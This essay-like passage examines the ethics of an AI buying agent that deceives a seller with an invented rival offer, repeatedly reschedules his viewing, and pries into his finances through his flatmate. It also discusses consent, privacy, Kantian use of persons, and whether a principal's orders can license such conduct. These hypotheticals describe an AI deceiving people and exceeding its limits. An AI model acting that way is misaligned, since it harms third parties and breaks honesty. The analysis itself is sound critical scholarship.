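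*Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Ichikawa 2021) borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Hallie Liberto. A woman has sex knowing that there is a small chance of pregnancy, and she becomes pregnant. She would have refused if she had known this would happen, but she did consent to the sex, because she accepted the risk. Omar also accepts a risk, because he knows that the buyer may be willing to pay more than she offers.

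It is less clear whether the gamble includes lies. Dougherty points out in a footnote to the 2013 paper that if a type of fraud becomes common, people expect it, but those it really deceives still haven't consented to it. That is a good answer to the argument that sellers agree to be bluffed because everybody bluffs about prices. Dougherty also allows that some false statements deceive no one, such as the tall tales in a bar where the regulars believe nothing they hear. "I couldn't possibly go above £210" may be like that between experienced hagglers. The invented rival seller is different, because that message works only if Omar believes it.

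In *Permissible Secrets*, Lazenby and Gabriel (2017) draw the line differently. They hold that people may keep some facts to themselves even when those facts are deal-breakers for someone else. A person selling a house, for example, does not have to disclose deeply personal facts about what happened in it. Occasionally, staying silent would reveal the secret, and then a person may deceive, but only as much as protecting the secret requires. Someone thinking about a former partner may answer "nothing in particular" when asked what they are thinking about, but may not make up a story about planning a wedding.

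If Dana's limit is a secret of this kind, she may refuse to reveal it and might even be excused for a bland denial. Inventing another seller with a £210 bicycle is like the wedding story and goes far beyond keeping her £280 limit private.

Omar could consent to that tactic too. He and Dana might agree that any lie is allowed while they haggle, as in poker. But he doesn't agree to this just by advertising a bicycle, so Dana's agent has to ask him if it wants his consent.

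### Scheduling

When Omar agrees to show the bicycle on Thursday at six, he gives up a claim over part of his evening. Dana could pay back £30, but can't give Omar back his time. Usman got an apology, but nobody could give him back the half hour he spent driving.

Suppose Dana's agent keeps her diary as efficient as possible and moves the viewing whenever something better comes up. It does this four times, always politely. Omar keeps two hours free on each of five evenings for a twenty-minute bicycle viewing. He also has to read each message, check his plans and reply.

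When he accepted the first appointment, he probably didn't agree to have a program reconsider it every time Dana's diary changed. Dougherty's paper on informed consent describes a similar case. Taylor asks whether she may do something to Cameron as a surprise, and Cameron says yes. If she then punches him, Cameron can reasonably complain that he didn't agree to that, even though the punch was a surprise. People who agree to something open-ended have a rough class of actions in mind, and their consent covers only that class. Someone who accepts an appointment has in mind changes for reasons like a late train or a sick child.

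Tilton and Ichikawa similarly conclude that agreeing to an act doesn't mean agreeing to every way of doing it. For example, if you tell visitors that they may come in, you haven't agreed to let them come back in the middle of the night and walk in without knocking.

Omar consented to each new time, but by the third change, refusing meant losing a buyer for whom he had already kept two evenings free. The agent put him in that position, and if he had known on Monday how many changes there would be, he might have found another buyer.

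Omar can waive the claim. If he says "Any evening this week, just text me before you set off," he has agreed to four changes and probably to ten. If his own agent handled the messages and he was going to be at home anyway, the changes would hardly affect him. His claim is over his time and attention, and the number of messages matters only because they use these up.

### Asking Lee about Omar

If Lee agrees to talk to Dana's agent, that settles any complaint that the agent has wasted Lee's time, but not any complaint Omar has. Only the person owed a duty can release someone from it. If Dana owes Omar a duty not to pry into his finances, Lee's willingness to discuss them doesn't release Dana from it.

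But Omar may not have such a claim. People constantly talk about their friends, and a rule requiring permission for every fact would be unworkable. Lee can surely tell a caller that Omar is out, or that the bicycle is blue, without asking him first.

The best-known attempt to sort these cases is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, from *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her view, a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. A description of a flow specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. For example, a family doctor may send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, in confidence, for treatment. Sending the same diagnosis to the patient's employer would violate the norms of medicine, even if the doctor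 was free to speak and the diagnosis was accurate.

Omar and Lee share the rent, which is presumably why Omar told Lee he was short of money. If Lee tells Omar's sister, who might lend Omar something, Omar may be embarrassed but would probably not feel betrayed. If Lee instead tells someone who is bargaining with Omar, the sender, subject and information are the same, but the change in recipient and terms is enough for a breach.

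Such norms are not just habit. Lazenby and Gabriel ground privacy in people's interest in having some control over how they present themselves to others. They cite the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need control over what others know in order to have different relationships with them. Omar can be a flatmate who worries about the rent and a seller who is in no hurry, but only if the buyer hasn't heard about his worries.

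Contextual integrity has a weakness: existing norms may be bad or may not cover a new practice. Nissenbaum presumes only that existing norms are right until shown otherwise, and a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better. Suppose Dana's agent asks Lee whether the bicycle is stolen. The agent is asking about Omar without his knowledge, and he would object if he had stolen it, but Dana has a good reason to ask. She can ask about the brakes for the same reason, since both questions are about what she is buying. Knowing about the rent would only help her press Omar for a better deal.

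Lee's consent may also be flawed. Lee might take the question for friendly concern, even if the agent says nothing false to encourage this. Lazenby and Gabriel describe a woman who learns from a friend that her date wrongly believes she is a Mormon, and that he would not sleep with her otherwise. She didn't cause the mistake, but they think she seriously wrongs him by sleeping with him without correcting it. If Lee would not have answered a buyer, and the agent has reason to think so, it can't rely on an answer that Lee meant for a friend.

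### Where the £45 goes

Now suppose the price would have settled at £250 without Lee's help. Lee confirms that Omar needs rent money, so the agent holds out until Omar comes down to £205. Omar's gain from the sale falls from £50 to £5, and Dana's rises from £30 to £75. The total is still £80, but a disclosure Omar never agreed to has moved £45, nine-tenths of what he would have gained, from him to Dana.

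As with the invented rival seller, the objection can't be only about the lost money. Suppose Omar had written, unprompted, "I need this gone by Friday, the rent's due", and the agent had then bought the bicycle for £205. He would have lost the same amount, and Dana might seem ungenerous, but she would not have invaded his privacy.

Omar would have a reasonable complaint about the agent's question to Lee even if it lost him no money. If Lee answered, but another buyer offered £249 before the agent could use the answer, and Dana paid £250, Omar would be no worse off. He would probably still be annoyed if he later learned what the agent had asked. His complaint would be reasonable even if Dana had felt sorry for him and paid £270, although it would then be rather minor.

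So the wrong seems to lie in the method Dana used, and the £45 measures the damage. This is also why she can't defend the question by pointing out that Omar freely accepted £205. He consented to the price, but not to the way she learned that he would accept it.

Dana might instead point out that information sometimes helps people trade. If both sides bluff too long, the sale falls through and they lose the whole £80, which a well-informed buyer could have prevented. Here, though, they would have traded at £250 anyway, so the information only changed who got what.

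### What does Omar need to know about the buyer?

Omar might want to know that he is dealing with an AI agent, who it acts for and what it is trying to achieve. Dougherty and the critics disagree, in effect, about whether his consent depends on knowing these things.

In Dougherty's main example from 2013, Aisha asks to leave her dog in the flat of a friend who loathes Chihuahuas. She says the dog is a Great Dane, gets the key and brings in a Chihuahua. The friend did not agree to that dog, so Aisha has in effect trespassed. Dougherty adds that she would still lack valid consent if she didn't know about the loathing and lied about the breed just in case her friend would refuse, provided the friend would in fact have refused.

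The parallel is clear if Omar's advert reads "no bots" and Dana's agent claims to be a person. It also holds if Omar didn't write that but does mind dealing with bots, and the agent claims to be a person in case he minds.

It is harder to say when silence invalidates consent. Bromwich and Millum (2018) object in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that the 2013 deal-breaker view can invalidate consent even when nobody has done anything wrong. For example, Candace stores some antique skis in Courtney's basement. Neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. The deal-breaker view implies that Courtney's consent was invalid, which seems silly.

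Bromwich and Millum propose that deception defeats consent by controlling a decision. In their example, Yadira wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him, or she could tell him that she is collecting for child refugees and keep the money. Either way, she controls his choice by using what she knows will decide it. They also count silence as deception when it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one. A run of chatty first-person messages from an account with a human name may well imply that a human wrote them.

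Lazenby and Gabriel offer a more detailed test. On their account, a person's consent is sufficiently informed if she has all the information to which she has a right. She has a right to a piece of information when:

1. it concerns a deal-breaker for her;
2. the other party has no strong interest in protecting it from scrutiny;
3. the other party knows it, or is responsible for not knowing it;
4. she has not waived or forfeited the right.

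People often waive the right to be told a fact by not asking about it, but only if the other party could not reasonably have expected that fact to matter to them. Omar, for example, can't complain that nobody told him the buyer was left-handed. But a developer can easily foresee that some sellers will care whether they are talking to software, so Omar's failure to ask about that doesn't settle whether he waived the right.

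The second condition does not help Dana much either. Someone who uses an agent because of a speech impairment has a good reason to keep the impairment private, but she can disclose that a message is automated without explaining why. On the third condition, Dana and her agent's developer both know that the agent is software.

Tilton and Ichikawa think deception often leaves consent intact, but that the person consented to something other than what happened. They think public conventions, rather than private preferences, fix what the person agreed to. Omar agreed to sell a bicycle to a buyer for a price, and his private dislike of software does not change that. If a buyer pays the price, the sale may therefore be consensual even though the conversation was not what he took it to be. This distinction seems sensible, and it fits Usman's complaint, which was far more about the evening than about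 who or what was typing.

Dougherty has since given up the deal-breaker view. Ichikawa, who reviewed the book in which Dougherty replaces it, thinks the new principle is too demanding. If a doctor with a foreign degree works among people who may be prejudiced against foreign training, the evidence leaves open whether each patient means to permit an operation by such a doctor. Under the new principle, the doctor must therefore investigate every patient's attitude, and operating without evidence of it counts as assault, even if the patient doesn't mind. Ichikawa reasonably finds this implausible.

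The same principle would require Dana's agent to find out whether Omar minds dealing with software. This demand is less strange than the one on the doctor, who would have to keep inviting prejudice against herself. An agent has no comparable standing to protect, and it can disclose that it is software in one line at the top of its first message. Omar can then stop replying if he objects.

Even if he wouldn't have objected, Ichikawa's view allows for a lesser wrong. Suppose you ask to use your neighbour's garden and a passing train drowns out her answer. She may well have said yes, but you should still check, and if you don't, you treat her rights carelessly without violating them. In the paper on informed consent, Dougherty likewise distinguishes a patient whose consent fails because a doctor withheld something decisive from one who would have agreed anyway and can complain only of negligence.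 An agent that hides what it is from a hundred sellers probably does the more serious wrong to some of them and the lesser one to the rest.

A notice has to be where people will see it. Dougherty holds that people who choose not to read a reasonable disclosure are responsible for their own ignorance, as when they tick the box under terms of a reasonable length. A line in the chat is a reasonable disclosure, and the notices that some statutes require presumably are too, but a clause deep in the marketplace's terms of service is not.

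Omar has less need to know who the agent acts for. He should know that it works for the buyer, since he might otherwise take it for a neutral assistant supplied by the marketplace, but he can sell a bicycle without knowing Dana's name or that she would pay £280. Lee has more need to know, because whether Lee answers at all is likely to depend on the fact that a buyer is asking and wants the answer in order to bargain. Pattison and colleagues propose that agents should identify their purpose and their principals to the websites they visit, and flatmates have at least as good a claim to be told.

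### When consent is not enough

Suppose Dana's agent does all of this properly. It says that it is software acting for a buyer, and it leaves Lee alone. Omar volunteers that his rent is due tomorrow and that nobody else has replied. The agent offers £205, and Omar, who knows everything he needs to know, accepts.

One might still think Dana has exploited him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes taking unfair advantage of someone as a hallmark of exploitation. Its main example is a mother who agrees to be a rich man's slave in return for her children's schooling. The rich man does not coerce her, if coercion means threatening to make someone worse off than if the two had never met.

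People obviously have the power to sell a bicycle cheaply, whereas plausibly nobody has the power to waive others' duty not to enslave them. If something is wrong with the price of £205, it must be the unfair division, in which Dana gets £75 and Omar gets £5 because his rent is due and hers is not.

Dana has no duty to buy a bicycle from Omar. If she had walked away, he would have been £5 worse off and would have had no grounds for complaint. It is a familiar puzzle how she could wrong him by making a deal that leaves them both better off. Perhaps people who have no duty to deal with each other still owe each other fair terms if they do. But this requires a standard for fair terms, and consent can't supply one, since Omar consents to £205 and would also have consented to £250. The market price might serve as the standard, if there is one. If three other sellers would sell similar bicycles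 for £205, Omar's rent seems irrelevant to whether that price is fair.

A person can also give real consent that the other party has no right to rely on. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a salesman tells the office manager that he will reveal she is a lesbian unless she gets him the latest sales leads. Almost everyone in the office already knows, and company policy entitles him to the leads. She takes the threat as a bad joke and gets him the leads. Her consent is voluntary and informed, but he tried to coerce her, so he could not reasonably believe that she agreed freely. Some philosophers conclude that he acted wrongly, and others that he only revealed a bad attitude.

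Dana's agent could do the same thing by threatening to report the bicycle as stolen unless Omar accepts £205. Omar, who has already decided to accept, might assume that the buyer is joking and say yes. Anyone who had made that threat could not reasonably believe that he agreed freely, but Dana didn't make it. She hasn't read the messages and knows only that a seller has accepted her offer. Whether it was reasonable to rely on Omar's consent therefore depends on whether the actor is Dana or her software.

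## Who is using the third party: the AI, its principal or its developer?

The accounts of using people were written for a single actor with a single intention, like Kant's borrower, who wants the money, thinks of the false promise and makes it himself. When Dana's agent tells Omar about a rival seller who doesn't exist, Dana supplies the end, a cheap bicycle, and the agent chooses the lie. The developer gave the agent whatever tendencies led it to lie instead of simply making a low offer.

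None of them looks much like the borrower. Dana may never have thought of a rival seller. The agent sent the message, but it doesn't get the £30, and it's unclear whether it wants anything. The developer wants to keep its subscribers, but nobody who works there has heard of Omar. If using someone merely as a means requires one mind that has the goal, makes the plan and disregards the person's consent, then perhaps nobody has used Omar that way.

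### What a maxim is

The borrower's *maxim*, the principle he acts on, is roughly to make a false promise whenever he needs money. Kleingeld describes maxims as the general premises people reason from when deciding what to do.

On Kleingeld's account, even whether an actor is using someone at all depends on the actor's reasoning. Suppose that at a music festival after dark, a woman sits down to keep out of the mud on what she thinks is a large bag, but is really a man who has drunk himself into a coma. Kleingeld says that she isn't using him, because the woman's reasoning involves only a bag, though an onlooker might say that she is using him as a seat.

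Another of her examples comes closer to Dana's case. If I buy you food while you are asleep because I know you want some, I serve one of your ends, but you haven't used me, since you weren't doing anything. Dana may well be asleep too when her agent writes to Omar, but she set the agent to work, so we can ask what principle she acted on. We can ask the same about the agent only if it acts on principles.

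### Can software act on a maxim?

For about twenty years, philosophers and computer scientists have been trying to make machines follow Kant's ethics. Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considers three ways a machine might apply the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. The machine might deduce actions from facts and check them for consistency, reason with everyday rules that allow exceptions, or revise its commitments until they fit together. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, discusses a later proposal to write Kantian principles in a formal logic of obligation. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a proof system for the Formula of Universal Law.

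A machine could test maxims in any of these ways without acting on one. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, asked Google's Gemini for the maxim of a man named Harry who had baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini replied that Harry's principle was to bake in such an oven even though it wastes energy, and it found a contradiction in everyone's doing so. This is competent Kantian homework, but it doesn't tell us whether Gemini acts on any principle of its own. (It may not be true of Harry either, who perhaps has only one oven.)

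Sanwoolu denies that AI systems are moral agents in Kant's sense, because they don't freely give themselves the moral law. A system with a duty built into it follows its design, like a child who never lies because a parent has forbidden it but doesn't yet understand why lying is wrong. Sanwoolu still thinks that designers can hold a system to moral constraints without holding it accountable, whereas some philosophers conclude that duty-based ethics doesn't apply to AI at all.

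The case for attributing intentions to software is better than the case for attributing Kantian freedom to it. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we have good evidence that a system has real beliefs and goals when we need them to explain what it does. Suppose Dana's agent mentions rival offers to sellers who seem anxious to sell, but not to sellers with a queue of buyers. Saying that the agent is trying to get the price down explains more than describing the network's arithmetic. List also requires that the goal make the difference, meaning that the agent would not have mentioned the offers without that goal and would do the same in similar circumstances with it.

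One could object that a language model has no beliefs or intentions because it only produces statistically likely words. List replies that internal states representing the world may help a model predict words, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. He adds that describing the model's algorithm doesn't rule out intentions, just as describing brain cells doesn't rule them out in people.

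*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. It points out that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model need not be using them intentionally. This doesn't rule out List's view, but it puts the burden of proof on him.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why the evidence is hard to get. A stick insect deceives by its shape. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. One way to test whether the dog is more like the poker player is to see what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just learned a habit.

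Someone could test Dana's agent the same way, by having sellers reply that they know every bicycle for sale in town. The agent would look more like the dog if it kept mentioning the £210 bicycle anyway, and more like the poker player if it changed its story to suit each seller's doubts. Even then, the model might be playing the part of a hard bargainer, and Smith and his colleagues think it unclear whether role-play counts as strategic deception. Or it might have misread a listing and be mistaken rather than lying.

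Asking the agent why it acted as it did doesn't help much. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such self-reports as weak evidence. Muse's explanation of why it had given out Robb's address is a self-report of this kind.

Suppose the tests all favour the poker player. The agent then intends Omar to believe something false and act on it, which seems to be enough for using him. But Kleingeld also asks whether the actor makes the use depend on consent *as a matter of moral principle*. Software with goals but no moral principles could never meet that condition. Like the dictator who picks only volunteers because it amuses her, it would use every seller merely as a means, even one whose informed agreement it had obtained.

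That is a strange thing to say about a program that is always polite. It seems better to say that the prohibition isn't addressed to such software. Kleingeld stresses that Kant's formula addresses "you", an actor who must examine their own principles critically.

### Looking at Omar instead

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts that focus on the actor from accounts that focus on the person treated. One actor-focused test is whether the actor could reasonably believe that Omar gave free and informed consent. The corresponding test focused on Omar is whether he actually gave it. He didn't, because he thought he was matching a real offer, and we can know that without looking inside the software.

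Omar's lack of consent may settle whether someone who used him did so *merely* as a means, but it doesn't settle whether anyone used him at all. On the encyclopedia's definition, using a person requires an intention. A parrot that squawks "two hundred and ten" at the right moment may mislead Omar too, but it doesn't use him, because it has no such intention.

Fahmy's account has a similar gap, since it requires the user to breach a duty to Omar, and software presumably has no duties. In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) raises the possibility that delegating harmful acts to AI might make ordinarily impermissible acts permissible. She is writing about life-and-death decisions, but the worry also arises when only £30 is at stake. If Dana would wrong Omar by telling the lie herself, it seems implausible that nobody wrongs him when her software tells it.

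### The question to Lee as a causal model

Defining "using" in terms of causes avoids the need to find a mind. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) nearly does this, in a form a computer can check. Its models list the available actions, background conditions, consequences, the goals of each action and the people who matter morally. They use equations to specify which events cause which, and a table to record which events affect which people, for better or worse. One event is a *but-for cause* of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first.

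They then define the Kantian terms:

- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects that person negatively.
- On Reading 1, an action treats a person *as a means* if it causes something that affects the person and that in turn causes one of the goals.
- On Reading 2, an action treats a person *as a means* if any of its direct consequences affects the person, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal.
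- An action is *permissible* if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means. In symbols, for every person *p*, Means(*p*) → End(*p*).

For the question to Lee, the action is *ask*, and the background condition is that Omar is *short* of money. The equations are:

*answer* := *ask* and *short*

*low price* := *answer*

Here *answer* means that Lee confirms Omar's shortage, and *low price* means that Dana pays £210 instead of £240. The low price is the only goal. It affects Dana positively and Omar negatively, since he loses £30. The answer affects Lee negatively, because it may lead to an awkward conversation at home.

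On Reading 1, asking treats Lee as a means, because the question causes the answer, the answer affects Lee, and without the answer Dana would have paid £240. But the low price does nothing for Lee, so asking doesn't treat Lee as an end and is therefore impermissible.

The conversation would still be impermissible if Lee enjoyed it. In Lindner and Bentzen's own example, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will make Celia happy. He isn't permitted to do this unless he also aims to make Alice happy. Likewise, a taxi passenger must also aim for the driver to earn money. Dana's agent could presumably make the conversation permissible by paying Lee £5 for the answer and aiming for Lee to have the money, though most people would think that paying Lee to inform on a flatmate made matters worse.

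On the formal definition, Omar counts as a means because the low price affects him and is a but-for cause of itself. Setting that aside, he counts as a means only if the disclosure itself affects him, which the modeller decides by adding a line to the table. The action does not treat him as an end, since its goal costs him £30. But he gains £10 compared with no sale, and a modeller who preferred that comparison could enter a plus instead of a minus, in which case the action would treat him as an end.

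Reading 2 counts more people as means. If Omar pays his rent late because he is £30 short, the question to Lee has affected Omar's landlord. The late rent doesn't help lower the price of the bicycle, so the landlord is a means on Reading 2 but not on Reading 1. Reading 2 would therefore permit asking Lee only if one of the goals also benefited the landlord.

The formalisation makes the verdict on Lee easy to check, but it does not represent consent or truth. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the false promise, Bob does wrong because his goal of keeping Alice's $100 forever harms her. If he had picked her pocket, the model would be the same apart from the name of the action. The formalisation also does not distinguish an honest "would you take £210?" from the invented rival seller, since both aim at the same price and cost Omar the same £30.

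This approach still depends partly on mental states, because someone has to enter the goals and so decide whose they are. Lindner and Bentzen also say that their models represent what the actor considers possible, so an actor uses only people whom she *knowingly* affects. Since Dana told her agent to ask Lee, Lee belongs in her model. If the agent had thought of asking Lee without telling her, Lee would be missing from her model and would appear only in the agent's, assuming that the agent can consider things possible.

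### Three ways to the same lie

In each of the following cases, Omar reads the same message about a rival seller, believes it and takes £210.

Suppose Dana tells her agent to invent the seller. The end and the plan are both hers, and the plan needs Omar to believe something false. She uses him merely as a means, just as she would if she typed the message herself. The 2011 reprint of Powers's paper contrasts people who act badly by means of a tool with computers that themselves refrain from evil. Dana is in the first group. Even if her tool has intentions, she is no more excused than if she had hired a willing human liar. One can also criticise the developer for building an agent that doesn't refuse such an order.

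Suppose Dana says "as cheaply as you can" and doesn't ask how. She still uses Omar to get the bicycle, and she assumes that he has freely agreed to the price. For Kleingeld, whether a person who acts on such a false assumption uses someone merely as a means depends on who is to blame for the assumption. A careful medical researcher hasn't used a test subject merely as a means if the subject's identical twin posed as the subject and gave consent as a trick. But a man who has sex with a visibly uncomfortable woman, believing that she consents, has used her merely as a means, because he should have noticed her discomfort.

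So it matters what Dana should have noticed. If this is her first purchase and she has good reason to think the agent is honest, she resembles the researcher. But if her last three purchases all involved a suspiciously cheap rival and she has stopped reading the log, she is to blame for not knowing.

Another possibility is that Dana doesn't care how the agent gets its prices. Her principle is then to take a low price whether or not the seller has really agreed to it. By Kleingeld's definition, she uses Omar merely as a means even if the agent happens to bargain honestly. This answers at least part of Eggert's worry, because Dana still has a maxim when she leaves the method to the software. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes clear boundaries and clarity of intent in its definition of good delegation, and Dana chose to provide neither.

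Finally, suppose Dana would have rejected the lie. She told the agent to be honest, had good reason to expect it would be, and is appalled when she reads the log. Like the researcher, she hasn't used anyone merely as a means. If she reads the log before paying and pays £210 anyway, she adopts the lie. If she reads it a week later, the use of Omar is already over. Keeping the £30 may then be wrong for a different reason, since benefiting from the agent's lie isn't the same as using Omar.

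It is natural to turn to the developer here. Suppose it rewarded the agent in training for low prices, saw that invented rivals produced them, and left this alone because subscribers like bargains. Deceived sellers are then part of its plan for keeping subscribers, and it uses them merely as means without knowing their names. (A company's intentions may be hard to identify too, but *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) notes that plenty of work defends the idea that groups can intend things.)

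If the developer never checked, it is more like the careless owner in Kleingeld's discussion of a mine whose runoff poisons a neighbour's well. That owner doesn't use the neighbour but still violates the Formula of Humanity by failing to promote the neighbour as an end, whereas an owner who deliberately uses the neighbour's land as a dump without asking uses the neighbour merely as a means.

In the remaining case, the developer took proper care, Dana gave honest instructions, and the agent has no maxims, so nobody has used Omar merely as a means. The message is still open to criticism. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* proposes judging a robot's behaviour by its effects and its conformity to moral norms, without a theory of the robot's psychology. Kleingeld forbids all deception on the ground that nobody can deceive without using someone merely as a means, but that reason doesn't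 apply if the software has no maxims. The message therefore breaks a rule for people, and developers can use that rule to decide what to prevent, but breaking it doesn't make the software a wrongdoer.

Omar's complaint hardly depends on any of this. He agreed to £210 because of a false statement, and his agreement is equally defective whether Dana ordered the lie or nobody meant to deceive him. Even if Dana is innocent, she has £30 that she got through the false statement. Once she finds out, she ought to tell him and should probably offer the money back.

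## Can the principal's instruction permit what the third party has not agreed to?

Dana can make many things permissible by telling her agent to do them. If the agent spent £240 of her money without asking, she would have a serious complaint, and if she had told it to, she would have none. The same goes for reading her diary or giving out her phone number. But her instruction isn't enough to permit everything the agent does for her. If she writes "tell Omar another seller wants £210", that doesn't by itself give the agent all the permission it needs.

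There is a short argument that it doesn't:

1. A person's consent releases others only from duties that they owe to that person.
2. Whoever bargains for Dana owes it to Omar not to deceive or coerce him.
3. If Dana's instruction makes anything permissible, it does so by giving Dana's consent.
4. So Dana's instruction cannot release her agent from the duty not to deceive or coerce Omar.

Software may not have any duties, so it is easier to test the argument on a human assistant who takes the same orders.

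Omar could waive the duty not to deceive him by agreeing that bluffing is allowed, but Dana could not waive it for him. That supports premise 2. Premise 3 is less secure, because an order might make an act permissible in some way other than by consent.

### A power over one's own claims

Premise 1 rests on a view of consent that Thomson worked out in detail in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). She took her vocabulary from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American jurist who separated several things that lawyers were all calling "rights". Omar has a *claim* against Dana that she not take his bicycle, which means she owes him a duty not to take it. Dana has a *privilege* of doing something, as regards Omar, if she owes him no duty not to do it. A *power*, in Thomson's definition as the legal theorist Ferzan quotes it, is "an ability to cause, by an act of one's own, an alteration" in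 somebody's rights. Omar has an *immunity* where other people lack the power to alter his rights.

On Thomson's account, if Y consents to X's doing something, X acquires a privilege of doing it *as regards Y*. She imagines telling someone that, for her part, they are free to assassinate the President. At most, she has given up her own complaint, and the President still has his. (Thomson isn't certain she has given up even that, since consent may fail when the person who accepts it is at fault for accepting.) Likewise, Dana can't complain about a lie she ordered told to Omar, but Omar still can.

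People can also give each other powers. Thomson's example is someone who says of her salad, "I leave it to you to dispose of it as you like." The hearer may now eat the salad or give it to a third person, who then owns it. Omar could similarly tell Dana that anyone she sends may collect his bicycle. If she then asks a friend to fetch it, her request does make it permissible for the friend to take it, but only because Omar gave her that power.

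Lawyers have a maxim for this, *nemo dat quod non habet*, which means that nobody can give what they do not have. They mostly apply it to stolen goods. If Omar had stolen the bicycle, Dana would not normally become its owner by paying him for it.

The word "normally" is needed because legal systems make exceptions for some honest buyers, and the real owner then loses the goods without having agreed to anything. Thomson accepts that this can happen. She rejects what she calls the Libertarian Thesis, that only the holders of rights can end them. It would be odd, for instance, to insist that the English really have a right to drive on either side of the road and merely a *legal* right to drive on the left. She thinks a legitimate lawmaker can take rights away if it acts permissibly. A legislature might therefore change what a buyer owes a seller, but Dana isn't a lawmaker and can't.

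### Moving the wrong to the author

Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), describes how an order can free the person who obeys it from blame. He calls someone who speaks or acts for another an "actor", and the person who owns those words and acts the "author". An agreement the actor makes within his authority binds the author as though the author had made it himself. If the author commands something against the law of nature, Hobbes's name for the rules of conduct that reason discovers, and the actor has already covenanted to obey, then "not he, but the Author breaketh the Law of Nature". Refusing would itself break that law, because it would break the covenant.

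On Hobbes's view, an assistant who had promised to obey Dana could lie to Omar without doing wrong, because the wrong would be Dana's. But the wrong would be no smaller, so Omar would still have grounds to complain about the lie despite her instruction.

It isn't clear that the assistant is excused either. Hobbes defines authority as the right to do an act, and says that to act by authority is to act by "Licence from him whose right it is". If Dana has no right to deceive Omar, she can't license the assistant to do it. Hobbes might answer that she does have the right, or would have it if there were no government. In his state of nature, as Thomson describes it, everyone has privileges with respect to everyone else, and nothing one person does infringes another's claims. But then Omar had no claim to the truth for Dana's order to remove. Thomson finds this view of the state of nature implausible,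 since people seem to have a claim against being harmed whether or not there is a government.

Hobbes also relies heavily on the promise to obey. If that promise excused the person who made it, a burglar could excuse himself by first promising someone to do as he was told. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Promises and Following Orders* (2013) denies that promising or swearing to follow orders excuses soldiers and police officers who enforce unjust laws. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, argues that promising to commit a serious injustice creates no obligation to commit it, not even one that other duties would outweigh. A £30 lie about a bicycle may not be serious enough for Renzo's principle to apply, but Thomson suggests that a promise to do something impermissible gives its recipient a claim only if the recipient isn't at fault for accepting it. Dana is plainly at fault if she accepts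 her assistant's promise to lie for her, so the assistant doesn't owe her the lie.

Kant discusses a nearly identical case, which Korsgaard (1996) quotes in *The right to lie*. A servant, on instructions, tells a visitor that his master is not at home. The master meanwhile slips out and commits a crime, which the watchman sent to arrest him would otherwise have prevented. Kant says the blame falls "also upon the servant", which implies that the master is guilty too. Kant's reason is that the servant violated a duty to *himself* by lying. If so, the master's permission is even less relevant, because the servant didn't owe that duty to the master. Agency law is closer to Kant than to Hobbes on this, since agents are normally liable for the wrongs they commit on instructions.

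Perhaps Dana's agent is more like a hammer than a servant. If so, it can't be blamed and needs no permission. But Dana's instruction no longer counts as permission either, because giving it is just how she acts, like swinging a hammer. The question is then whether Dana may deceive Omar, and she can't settle that by telling herself to go ahead, because a duty she could waive whenever she liked would not bind her.

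### Following orders

Someone with a *justification* did nothing wrong in the circumstances, while someone with an *excuse* did something wrong but deserves little or no blame for it.

Suppose Dana invents another seller who wants £210, and her assistant believes her and repeats the claim to Omar. The assistant has misled Omar but has an excellent excuse. The excuse is weaker if the assistant knows the seller is invented but will be sacked for refusing to lie. Neither excuse reduces what Omar was entitled to, and neither helps Dana, because she knew the claim was false and her job wasn't at risk.

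Excuses also don't help much in deciding what to do. The assistant can't justify lying by reasoning that people will be understanding about it later. Similarly, a developer deciding how an agent should respond to an order to lie needs to know which acts are permissible. An agent has no rent to pay or job to lose, and the only usual excuse for obeying that clearly fits software is that someone misinformed it.

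Estlund, in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), argues that orders can sometimes justify an act, not just excuse it. In his example, a court has sentenced a man to twenty years for embezzling $1,000. Jason, his jailer, can see that anything over five years is indefensible, and after five years he could easily let the man escape. Estlund thinks Jason may, and in fact must, keep him locked up. He extends the argument to an executioner who knows the condemned man is innocent, and to soldiers on the unjust side of a war. He accepts that these victims are wronged, but thinks the person who carries out the order can still be acting rightly.

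If Estlund is right, Omar's claim to the truth doesn't by itself prove that Dana's assistant must not lie to him. An order's authority might justify the lie without anyone's consent.

But Jason's order gets its authority from a trial with fair rules, a competent jury and a strong presumption of innocence. Estlund says a jailer has no such duty when a government is rounding up its opponents, and that even a good court can't make it right to torture someone. A soldier, he writes, "is not exonerated simply because he was following orders". Nobody considered Omar's side before Dana gave her order. She decided alone, and she stood to gain £30.

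Renzo points to another difference. The prisoner is subject to the court, so perhaps he has a duty to put up with its honest mistakes. If state A mistakenly orders its citizens to attack state B, the people of B have no such duty, because they were never under A's authority, just as Omar was never under Dana's.

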